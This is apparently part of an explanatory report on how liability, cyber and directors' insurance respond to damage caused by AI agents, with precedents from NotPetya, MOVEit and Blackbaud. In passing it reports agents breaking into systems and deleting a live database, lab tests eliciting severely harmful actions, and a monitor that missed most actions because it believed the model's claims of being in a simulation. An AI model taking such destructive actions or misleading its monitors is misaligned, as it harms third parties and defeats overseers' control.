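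How the victim words its claim can also affect which policy applies. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that insurers usually look at the legal nature of a claim rather than the technology involved. A complaint about defective software points to E&O cover, while one about exposed data points to cyber cover. Many technology companies buy both in a combined policy, which leaves fewer gaps between them.

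In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains that E&O and directors' policies are usually *claims-made*. The policy in force when the victim makes its claim applies, even if the incident happened earlier. An *occurrence* policy covers accidents that happened during its term, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy may also exclude conduct before a *retroactive date*.

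The victims of Anthropic's January 2026 break-in did not learn of it for about seven months. If they sued in 2027, Anthropic would normally claim on its 2027 policy, so an AI exclusion added at that renewal could remove cover for the 2026 break-in. Many claims-made policies let the insured avoid this by reporting a known incident before the current policy expires, so a company that discovers a break-in should tell its insurer even if nobody has complained.

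Research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, found that professional liability (E&O) insurers moved during 2025 from saying nothing about AI to either expressly covering it or excluding it completely. The insurer CFC is adding express AI cover to its technology E&O, professional and cyber policies. Fenwick notes that other insurers are refusing to cover liability for AI outputs, and that wording that expressly covers AI can narrow cover if it lists only a few situations.

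### General liability and Verisk's exclusions

Most US businesses have commercial general liability insurance for claims by outsiders. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some kinds of copyright infringement in advertisements.

General liability insurance offers little help after a computer break-in. The standard form defines property damage in terms of tangible property and states that electronic data is not tangible. It also excludes claims over lost or corrupted data. If an agent wipes a third party's database, the deployer's insurer can usually refuse to pay without relying on an AI exclusion.

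Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes what each removes:

| Form | Policy it modifies | Harm it excludes if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
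| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods sold or work finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. The agents in the 2026 incidents would meet this definition because their models can write text and code. The definition depends on what the system can do, so an insurer would not have to show that a deletion was itself "content".

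The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many American courts read broadly. If an agent built on a language model runs a warehouse and sends a forklift into a visitor, a general liability policy would normally cover the visitor's injury and broken laptop, but CG 40 47 would remove cover for both. With only CG 40 48, the company would still be covered for both.

Cyber policies often exclude bodily injury and physical damage, so the warehouse company might have no other policy that covers them. Business Quarter reports that Beazley introduced cover for physical damage earlier in 2026, but only if a malicious cyber incident caused it. An accident caused by the company's own agent would probably not qualify. Verisk's forms therefore matter most when an agent does physical harm, and have little effect on the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered.

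Insurers are adopting AI exclusions, though it is hard to tell how many customers they affect. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) repeats an Insurance Business count of 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of 2026. Kenneally cautioned there that insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026) likewise notes that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions but not all had put them into effect.

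George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's exclusions immediately. His company sells cover for the gap in coverage those exclusions create, so he had a commercial reason to expect it to be large.

### Directors' liability and Berkley's exclusion

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders for how they ran the business. After a serious incident, shareholders might allege that directors ignored warnings about an agent or exaggerated its safety. A company whose systems the agent damaged would usually sue the deployer rather than its directors, and if the deployer is listed, its D&O policy generally covers the deployer itself only for claims about its shares. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed rising D&O costs.

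The broadest published AI exclusion comes from the US insurer W. R. Berkley. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intends it for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, the last of which cover people who manage employee benefit plans. Policyholder Pulse lists what it removes:

- claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI
- claims over statements or disclosures about AI
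- alleged violations of laws on AI or AI disclosures
- demands or regulatory requirements to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks

Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes Berkley's definition of AI. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is broader than Verisk's definition, which requires an ability to create content or responses. Berkley's would also include a program that flags suspicious payments or plans delivery routes.

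Berkley's exclusion, as Big I quotes it, also applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so the insured doesn't need to have used AI itself. If shareholders sued a company's directors for leaving its systems open to someone else's agent, the insurer could rely on the exclusion even though the company was the victim.

Jones Day advises policyholders that courts expect exclusions to be clear and interpret them narrowly. It recommends negotiating exceptions for incidental uses of AI and for ordinary risks such as negligence and security failures. A narrow reading should help a director who used AI to polish a misleading announcement, since the lawsuit would be about the announcement. It would be much less persuasive if an agent caused the damage itself, because an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI almost certainly covers that.

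Rough Notes' *AI exclusions* lists AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE as insurers with wording that restricts AI claims. Big I's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* finds sweeping exclusions in management liability, E&O, employment, fiduciary and crime policies, but not in cyber policies so far. An insurer can restrict AI claims in one kind of policy and accept them in another, so a company can't tell from the insurer's name whether it is covered.

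### State-backed attacks

Older exclusions in cyber policies could also limit cover for an agent's victim. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude at least the most serious state-backed attacks from new and renewed standalone cyber policies, including attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Some policies exclude state cyber operations more broadly. The requirement followed disputes over NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that Western governments attributed to Russia.

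OpenAI and Anthropic did not run their agents for a government, so this exclusion should not affect claims by the agents' victims. Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it, but an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it could not refuse a claim merely because the attacker might have been a state.

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute is less straightforward because the institute is part of a government. Some of the market's model clauses define a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer system to disrupt another system or damage its information. An insurer could argue that a state was using the computer, and the victim could answer that the institute was running a test and did not use the model to harm anyone. The victim should win, since the clause describes a purpose and not just a result. But insurers wrote these clauses for deliberate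 attacks, and they don't fit a government's runaway agent well.

### Widespread events

Salangsang reports that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's mistake. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that insurers have not modelled how much of their risk depends on a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

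Damage by an agent to one company would not normally count as a widespread event, but a faulty model update that made thousands of agents delete their owners' files on the same day probably would. Each owner might then have no cover, even though its own loss was modest and an insurer would have paid for the same deletion if it had happened alone.

A separate, lower limit for widespread events would be fairer than a complete exclusion, because the customer would keep some cover and the insurer could still calculate the most it might have to pay. Chubb introduced wording in 2021 that lets customers buy separate limits for widespread cyber events. Neither a limit nor an exclusion would solve the problem Anthropic described to investors, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

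### Intentional acts

Liability insurance normally excludes the insured's deliberate wrongdoing. California's Insurance Code also bars insurers from paying for losses caused by an insured's wilful act, but preserves cover for negligence by the insured or its agents. That wording dates from the 19th century, so "agents" means people or companies acting for the insured, not AI agents.

The exclusion for deliberate acts generally concerns what people at the insured company intended, so an AI agent's persistence in pursuing an attack does not make the attack the insured's deliberate act. Many policies apply the exclusion only after a court's final decision, and only to the conduct of senior managers. The Railway engineer who admitted testing agents on Primcloud would find it harder to avoid the exclusion, because he chose the target. Railway might keep its own cover if no senior manager had approved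 the test.

This exclusion can work against victims. To win under the main US computer-misuse statute, a victim must prove that the defendant intended the access, and that proof could give the insurer a reason not to pay. LASST's argument that the law should attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI carries the same risk in a case over damages. OpenAI could pay many judgments without insurance, but a victim suing a start-up may need the insurer's money. That victim has good reason to base its case on negligence, even if it has some evidence of intent.

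### Liability taken on by contract

A policy that excludes liability taken on by contract still covers the deployer's own share of a loss, because the deployer would owe that share under tort law anyway. The insurer can refuse to pay the developer's share if the deployer owes it only because it agreed to indemnify the developer.

Standard general liability policies exclude liability that a company assumes by contract, but they make an exception for many promises to take on another company's tort liability. The exception applies only to bodily injury and property damage. Technology E&O and cyber policies often have much narrower exceptions. If a deployer has agreed to indemnify another company, its insurance might therefore cover the indemnity when its agent drives a forklift into a visitor but not when the agent corrupts a database, even though the same contract clause covers both.

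A developer can ask to be added to the deployer's policy as an *additional insured*. The developer can then claim on the policy directly, so it depends less on the indemnity. But the two companies usually share one limit, which an expensive claim can exhaust.

### How cyber insurers are changing their wording

Cyber insurers are mostly explaining how existing cover applies to AI, not adding exclusions. Claims Journal describes MSIG, QBE and Beazley as reviewing or adapting their wording, but the three have announced different amounts:

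- **MSIG:** Ryan Kratz, its head of cyber for North America, said insurers will need to review policy language continually. He did not describe a specific change.
- **QBE:** The company has improved cover for some AI risks. Serene Davis, its global head of cyber, said losses remain covered if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. She calls AI a "risk amplifier", not a fundamentally new cyber risk.
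- **Beazley:** The company added what Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) describes as a "clarifying endorsement" for AI-related attacks, as well as its cover for shutdowns and regulatory allegations.

Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) notes that Beazley's wording on attacks remains subject to the policy's existing terms. The wording confirms that an insured incident stays insured when AI contributes to it, but it doesn't make an agent's mistake an insured incident. QBE's statement has the same limit because it assumes that a conventional cyber incident has happened. Both statements reassure a company attacked by someone else's agent, but neither settles the PocketOS problem.

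Some insurers may instead narrow their coverage. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for systemic events. The industry is also discussing liability for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. That distinction would be hard to apply. The agent at PocketOS, for example, was designed to run commands but not to delete live data.

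Hinton's article on AXA XL cites research by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that most insurers remain silent on AI. Phillips criticises this because both sides must argue about vague wording after a loss. But silence can be better for the insured than a clear exclusion, particularly since courts tend to resolve doubts in the insured's favour. Fenwick warns that insurers can remove cover for AI losses by narrowing a definition elsewhere in the policy, without adding anything called an AI exclusion. This may be the greater danger, because few customers notice such a change. Fenwick still considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now.

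Even a policy that expressly covers AI claims may pay little, because insurers often put a *sublimit* on them, which is a lower maximum within the policy's overall limit. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. That amount would have covered a tenth of the cost of restoring the victim's systems in the invented incident.

### Policies written for AI

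A few insurers sell separate AI policies. Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as providers of cover for risks such as poor model performance, false outputs and intellectual property claims. Some products pay when a model's measured performance falls below a set standard. That suits a model that gradually becomes less accurate, but the policy might not pay if an agent completes 99.9% of its tasks correctly and still deletes a company's only database.

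Testudo's policy covers liability for third parties' financial losses caused by negligent errors in AI outputs. It also covers injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property claims and accidental disclosure of protected information. If an agent sends a destructive command to someone else's system, the victim's claim could fit the financial loss wording, since the command is a model output.

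Big I describes Testudo's policy as one for companies that use other vendors' AI. At launch, Testudo did not intend to insure developers, vendors that sell AI as a service, or companies that modify a general model to build their own product. These are the companies that could most directly make an agent safer. PocketOS might have qualified for the policy, but Anthropic and Cursor would not have.

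Public descriptions of AI policies seldom include a dollar limit. Kenneally told Hinton that the policies are usually narrow and that their limits can be low relative to the risk. She thinks they mostly suit frequent losses of a predictable size. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if insurers believe they lack that evidence. However, insurers do have little claims history to work from.

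*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment of generative AI against nine criteria that insurers use to decide whether they can insure a risk. Generative AI failed three and was under strain on five others. The main problem was that insurers cannot easily see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the controls they describe.

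Ordinary security checks do not fill that gap. Kenneally found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of 357 publicly reported AI incidents. Her sample includes many harms unlike break-ins, such as discrimination and invented legal citations, so the share would probably be lower for runaway agents. A stronger password can keep an agent out of a stranger's account, but it doesn't prevent an agent that already has access from deleting a file it should keep.

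Insurers can't set a price from laboratory tests either. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with about 31% for Opus 5. But Anthropic designed the tests to provoke harmful behaviour, and it does not know how often similar conditions occur in ordinary use. Insurers need that frequency to estimate how many claims they will receive.

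### What the insured told its insurer

A company with the right policy can still lose its cover because of what it wrote in its application. Insurers ask about safeguards, and Halbreich warns that answers about AI governance can become warranties that the insurer later uses to deny a claim. In California, an insurer can retroactively cancel a policy over a misstatement that was important to its decision to offer cover, even if the misstatement was innocent.

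Agents pose a particular risk for insurance applications because a company may switch their safeguards on and off. In an article on the Anthropic incidents, Hinton points out that an applicant could truthfully list controls that were not running when the agent caused damage. Anthropic had safeguards that would have blocked the three main incidents, but it ran its hacking tests without them.

A control can also fail while it is running. Anthropic later tested a monitor that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A company using the first version could truthfully tell an insurer that it monitored its agents, though that monitor would have missed nearly everything caught by the version without the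 reasoning.

The insured also has to prove what happened. AXA XL and S-RM warn that traditional logs may not be enough and advise companies to keep the agent's prompts, responses and tool calls. These records could help a victim prove negligence against the company, but they are still worth keeping, because without them the company may struggle to show that its policy covers a loss.

### The invented incident after insurance

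Suppose the deployer in the invented incident has a liability policy with a $10 million limit and a $1 million retention. Under several liability, it owes the victim $8 million, and it has $3 million of its own.

If the policy covers the claim, the deployer pays the first $1 million and its insurer pays the other $7 million. The developer and the hosting provider pay their own shares. The victim then bears only the $4 million that reflects its own fault, instead of the $9 million it bore when the deployer had no insurance.

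The developer and host then ask the deployer to reimburse, under its indemnities, the $8 million they have paid between them. The policy still has $3 million left, but the insurer will not pay it if the policy excludes contractual liability. The deployer itself has only $2 million left. If the developer and host divide that in proportion to what they paid, the developer gets $1.5 million and the host $500,000.

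If an AI exclusion removes all of the deployer's cover, the deployer can again pay only $3 million. The victim bears $9 million, or $4 million if it has its own $5 million cyber policy that pays in full.

| Outcome | Developer | Deployer | Host | Deployer's insurer | Victim's insurer | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's policy pays, before the indemnities | $6 million | $1 million | $2 million | $7 million | Nothing | $4 million |
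| Deployer's policy pays, after the indemnities | $4.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $7 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| AI exclusion applies, victim has no insurance | $6 million | $3 million | $2 million | Nothing | Nothing | $9 million |
| AI exclusion applies, victim has its own policy | $6 million | $3 million | $2 million | Nothing | $5 million | $4 million |

The table leaves out legal costs. In many liability policies, the money an insurer spends on lawyers reduces the limit. If the defence cost more than $3 million, less than $7 million would remain for the victim.

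The last row also assumes that the victim's insurer recovers none of its $5 million. Through subrogation, it could claim part of the $11 million that the other companies pay. In many states, the insurer must wait until the victim has recovered its whole loss, but the policy can change that rule. If the insurer could take its $5 million first, the victim would bear $9 million again, despite having bought insurance.

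## What insurance claims after large cascading breaches show

No large insurance claim over a runaway AI agent appears to be public. The closest precedents are earlier events in which a problem at one supplier, or in one piece of software, spread to many companies. Insurers covered only part of those losses, and victims seem to have recovered little from the company where the problem began.

### How much insurers covered

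In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and made computers around the world unusable. In May 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, to steal data from organisations that used it. In February 2024, ransomware shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles payments between American healthcare providers and insurers. The CrowdStrike outage happened that July. In late summer 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for about five weeks.

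| Event | Estimated loss | Estimated insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $10 billion worldwide | About $3 billion | About 30% |
| MOVEit | Up to $15.8 billion, probably much too high | No established estimate | Unknown |
| Change Healthcare | $3.1 billion for UnitedHealth alone | No established estimate | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | $0.54–1.08 billion | 10–20% |
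| Jaguar Land Rover | £1.9 billion in the UK | Reportedly none of JLR's own loss | Unknown, probably low |

These figures measure different things, and some are little more than informed guesses. The $10 billion figure for NotPetya came from a White House assessment that the government never published in detail. The insured figure came from Property Claim Services, which collects loss data from insurers. Most of those insured losses were claimed under property and other policies that insurers had not sold as cyber cover.

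The MOVEit figure is the least reliable. The security company Emsisoft counted nearly 96 million affected people and multiplied that number by $165, IBM's average cost per stolen record. This method exaggerates the cost of a very large breach because IBM's average came from much smaller breaches, and some costs, such as hiring investigators, do not rise in proportion to the number of records.

UnitedHealth's $3.1 billion covers its own response and lost business in 2024, but not the losses of hospitals, clinics and pharmacies that could not get paid. The consultancy First Health Advisory estimated that providers were losing more than $100 million a day early in the outage. Much of that was income that arrived once the system was working again. Clinics that had to borrow money or close still suffered real losses, but nobody seems to have added them up reliably.

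Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, expected policies to cover only 10–20% of Fortune 500 companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, excluding Microsoft's, because large companies had high retentions and their limits were low compared with their losses. The risk modeller CyberCube estimated the worldwide insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated it at $300 million to $1 billion. All three companies made their estimates within weeks of the outage, using models rather than paid claims.

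Waiting periods also reduced the share of losses that insurance covered. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, and a company that restored its computers before its waiting period ended may have had no claim for lost business.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that classifies major cyber events, estimated that the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) caused losses of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, with JLR bearing over half. The centre modelled JLR's lost production and the effects on its suppliers and dealers. The trade publication The Insurer reported that JLR had not finished buying cyber insurance before the attack.

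Cyber policies often cover income a company loses when its IT provider fails, but less often cover income lost when a customer stops ordering. A JLR supplier with working machines but no orders could therefore have cyber insurance and still have no claim.

### How quickly money arrived

The fastest large payments were loans. UnitedHealth set up a lending programme within about ten days of the Change Healthcare attack and eventually advanced about $9 billion to providers, interest-free. The loans kept many providers open, but some providers later sued over the repayment demands. Others sued for their losses, and a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Minnesota.

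About four weeks after the JLR attack, the British government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion bank loan to the company, mainly to protect its suppliers. JLR also paid some suppliers early. Neither step compensated them for orders they had lost. A negligence claim by the suppliers against JLR would have faced the English rule on pure economic loss, because they had lost orders without any damage to their property. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal ruined in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on work it could not do while the power was off.

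Recoveries from the other companies were small or are still in dispute. The small Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc could never have paid billions of dollars, and no large recovery from it is known. CrowdStrike offered customers discounts and extra services. More than two years after the outage, Delta was still arguing over whether its contract limits what it can recover.

### Merck and the war exclusion

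Insurance claims can also take years when the insurer disputes coverage. The American drugmaker Merck used M.E.Doc in its Ukrainian office. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total, according to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). Carrier Management reported that Merck put its damage at about $1.4 billion.

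Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of loss they do not exclude. Together they provided up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Merck's claim for losses from NotPetya only partly fits that attack's reputation as a case of silent cover. The policies expressly treated the corruption of data and software as physical damage, but they did not mention cyberattacks by a state.

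Most of the insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck disputed that conclusion, but the courts did not have to resolve the dispute.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, so they relied on "hostile", which they took to mean any government action that shows ill will or a desire to harm. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not extend to an attack on a civilian company that sold accounting software to civilian customers, even if a government had ordered the attack.

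The court relied mainly on the general rule that courts read exclusions narrowly. Earlier cases also supported its decision. One court had applied a war exclusion to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a flare landed on it, because the flare was part of a military operation. Another had refused to apply one to a Pan Am airliner that hijackers destroyed. The trial judge had added that insurers knew about state cyberattacks and had not changed their wording.

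The insurers' reading had some basis, because the exclusion applies in peacetime and "hostile" adds little to "warlike" if it means military. But the insurers wrote the policies and could have mentioned cyberattacks. The court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so a company that was attacked during an invasion could still lose its claim.

Merck reported its loss in July 2017 and sued in August 2018. It won in the trial court in December 2021 and on appeal in May 2023. The state's Supreme Court then agreed to hear the case, but the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential and that more than 30 insurers were involved at the start.

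Many of those insurers settled earlier, so Merck probably did not wait until 2024 for all of its money. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million, just under 40% of the total cover. The food company Mondelez sued Zurich over a similar claim of more than $100 million and settled four years later, in 2022. Both companies could afford to keep operating during their disputes, but a business the size of PocketOS might not be able to.

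K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) calls the Merck decision the first by an appeals court on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. The decision helps companies harmed by an AI agent mostly because the court read the exclusion narrowly. Courts will do the same when an insurer tries to deny a claim over an agent using an exclusion written for something else.

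An all-risks policy like Merck's would also suit an agent accident unusually well, because its cover for corrupted data did not require an attacker. Another clause, on computer failures without physical damage, did require "a malicious act directed at" Merck, so it would not cover an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake. But few companies can now rely on property insurance for such a loss. From 2020, Lloyd's required property insurers in its market to state whether they covered cyber losses, and many chose to exclude them.

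### MOVEit and the companies along the chain

NotPetya mostly destroyed data, and the companies it hit argued about their own losses. In the MOVEit breach, criminals stole personal data, so most of the lawsuits came from the people affected, many of whom had never heard of the software.

One affected company, PBI Research Services, used MOVEit to handle records for pension funds and life insurers. A retiree might have dealt only with the pension fund, which had hired PBI, which had bought the software from Progress. The lawsuits named companies at all three levels. Judge Allison Burroughs is handling the federal cases together in Massachusetts.

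The defendants first argued that many of the people suing had suffered no injury that a court could remedy. Judge Burroughs rejected most of that argument in December 2024. In July 2025, she dismissed some claims in a group of test cases but let negligence claims continue against Progress and companies that had used its software.

Companies that used MOVEit have a reasonable defence. The flaw was unknown when the criminals exploited it, and a company that bought a respected product and promptly installed the patch may not have been careless. Claimants can reply that the company did not need to leave years of personal records on a file-transfer server. That argument is about the company's own conduct, so it could succeed even if nobody outside Progress could have found the flaw.

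Magistrate Judge Levenson (2026), in *In re: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, describes the companies at the far end of the chain as businesses that neither contracted with Progress nor used MOVEit directly. The claimants still asked the court to make these companies provide information about their own cybersecurity practices. A pension fund's firewall has little to do with a flaw on PBI's server. The fund's checks on PBI are more relevant, because the fund controlled which supplier it used and what data it sent.

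Some of these companies have paid to end the litigation. Law360's *In re: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* lists a $2.5 million settlement that Bank of America and the accounting firm EY reached with nearly 200,000 people in April 2026. A family-owned Nebraska bank had agreed in March to pay $2.4 million. Neither payment came from Progress, whose software contained the flaw.

The first settlement, which came nearly three years after the theft, comes to about $12.50 per person before lawyers' fees. That is far less than the $165 per record used in the $15.8 billion estimate, although the settlement does not measure the whole loss.

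Progress's insurance was far smaller than the possible claims. It told investors that it had $15 million of cyber cover for the period, some of which an earlier incident had used. If Progress had owed $1 to each affected person, the total would have been about six times its original limit. Customers with more money or separate insurance were therefore attractive defendants, regardless of how much they had contributed to the theft.

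In 2023, Progress also disclosed that an insurer had notified it of a subrogation claim. Other insurers had already sued the hosting company Blackbaud on the same kind of claim.

### The insurers' claim against Blackbaud

In 2020, a ransomware attacker spent several months in Blackbaud's systems and copied the donor records of charities, schools and other nonprofits. Blackbaud announced the breach that July and assured its clients they did not need to do anything. In September, it admitted the attacker might have accessed unencrypted bank details and Social Security numbers.

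Many Blackbaud clients hired their own lawyers and forensic investigators, notified donors and paid for credit monitoring. Insurers covered much of these costs for 97 of them. Travelers paid about $1.56 million, and a group of insurers led by Philadelphia Indemnity paid more than $600,000. Together, the payments averaged only about $22,000 a client. The insurers then sued Blackbaud in Delaware to get the money back.

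The trial court dismissed the case in March 2024 and dismissed a revised version in April 2025, this time without permission to try again. It gave two main reasons:

- **The combined claim:** The insurers had described the clients' losses together. The court wanted to know what each client had spent, and which privacy laws had required it to act.
- **The cause of the expenses:** The court thought the insurers had not connected the expenses to any broken promise. Blackbaud had agreed to take reasonable steps to limit the harm from a breach, and treating that as a promise to pay for every breach would have made it strictly liable.

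On February 13, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Seitz (2026), in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*, wrote that the insurers had alleged enough for their claims to proceed. They had named every client, and the clients had all signed identical contracts and incurred the same kind of expenses. Blackbaud also knew better than anyone what data the attacker had reached, and it could ask for details about each client later in the case.

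The trial court had relied on New York cases in which health insurers sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. Those insurers had not identified the patients, whose illnesses and histories all differed. Seitz was not persuaded by the comparison, because a charity's bill for notifying its donors raises far fewer individual questions than a case of lung cancer.

On causation, the Supreme Court held that the insurers had relied on several security promises, not just the one about limiting harm. The insurers alleged that Blackbaud had kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers that it did not update, ignored an analyst's warnings, failed to require multi-factor authentication, and left clients to investigate the data breach themselves. Under New York law, which governed the contracts, a breach of contract has to be a "substantial factor" in causing the loss, and whether it was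 is normally a question for trial.

The insurers have not won any money yet. Blackbaud can still contest the facts and rely on any limits on damages in its contracts. Teppler and Davis (2026), in *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals A New Era For Cyberinsurance*, treat the decision as a landmark but admit that it reads like "a procedural correction". The procedure matters because few insurers would sue over $22,000 but many would sue over $2.1 million, so by letting the insurers combine their claims, the court made it affordable to pursue a supplier that had caused many small losses.

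Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* quotes lawyers who expect suppliers to respond by adding limits on liability or subrogation to their contracts, and expect insurers to check for those terms before selling a policy. A company that accepts such terms from the developer of its AI agent may then pay more for insurance.

The ruling would be less helpful to an insurer whose policyholder had no contract with the company that caused the loss. The insurers had also accused Blackbaud of negligence, but they did not appeal when the trial court dismissed that claim. The surviving part of their case depends entirely on promises Blackbaud made to its clients. Hugging Face's insurer could not use the same argument over the July break-in, because the break-in did not involve any promise OpenAI had made to Hugging Face as a customer. It would need a claim in tort or under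 a computer-misuse statute.

### Accumulation

All of these events hit many companies at once. Insurance normally works because one customer's loss tells the insurer little about the next customer's.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. On average the insurer pays $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies run agents on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing and causing the loss at every company. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it would need a much larger reserve to survive that year.

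An insurer can limit its exposure to floods by covering buildings in different places. Si (2026) explains in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* that this does not work for AI, because companies in different countries and industries run functionally identical systems. For example, a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Singapore might use agents built on the same model.

Insurers respond partly by paying less of each claim. Higher retentions, longer waiting periods and lower limits for widespread events all reduce their maximum loss from a single failure. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that these terms protect insurers quite well. The cyber insurance market could absorb even the highest of the three estimates because most of the loss stayed with the insured companies.

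Insurers also pass some of the risk to others. Reinsurers cover part of an insurer's losses, though a reinsurer that works with many insurers faces the same accumulation on a larger scale. Since 2023, some insurers have sold cyber catastrophe bonds. Investors receive interest but lose some or all of their money if cyber losses pass an agreed level. Beazley's first bond was for $45 million, which would cover a very small part of the losses from an event like NotPetya.

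A third response is to find out what customers have in common. Insurers already ask which cloud providers a customer uses, and they could ask the same about AI models. The answers will be incomplete. Many companies that lost data through MOVEit had never bought it, and a company may likewise not know which model its payroll supplier uses.

### AI losses under other labels

To price accumulation, an insurer also needs to know how many of its past claims involved AI. In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* reported that the company had few confirmed AI losses but faced a large "grey area" in which AI probably played a part but nobody could prove it. It added that claims data might underestimate the risk.

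Allianz Commercial, the group's business insurance arm, went further in November. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, while it does not reach the top 20 causes of loss in claims data. Allianz's explanation is that insurers record many AI losses as cyber, directors' liability or product liability claims, and that most have no system for tracking AI's role. Employees may also use AI tools without telling anyone. Allianz is building a way to classify claims by cause, with four groups:

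| Group | Part AI played | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An AI system's mistake, decision or output caused the harm | A driver-assistance system allegedly missed a vehicle in a truck's blind spot |
| Related | The loss arose from how people managed or described AI | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about a company's AI |
| Accelerated | AI made a harmful activity larger or more effective | Criminals use a deepfake to commit fraud |
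| Dependency | AI did not cause the event, but reliance on it made the loss worse | A retailer loses its AI forecasting in an outage and has to run its warehouses on paper |

An agent's deletion of a live database, as happened at PocketOS, would be a direct AI loss. The break-in at Hugging Face would be one too, although an insurer that paid a claim for it would probably record it as an ordinary intrusion. Dependency losses could also grow as agents replace staff who knew how to do the work by hand.

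Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells insurance against these risks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The argument that labels can hide AI losses is still convincing, because most of the insured loss from NotPetya in 2017 fell outside cyber policies. But if nobody can identify AI's part in a claim, nobody can tell how large the hidden losses are, and they could be modest.

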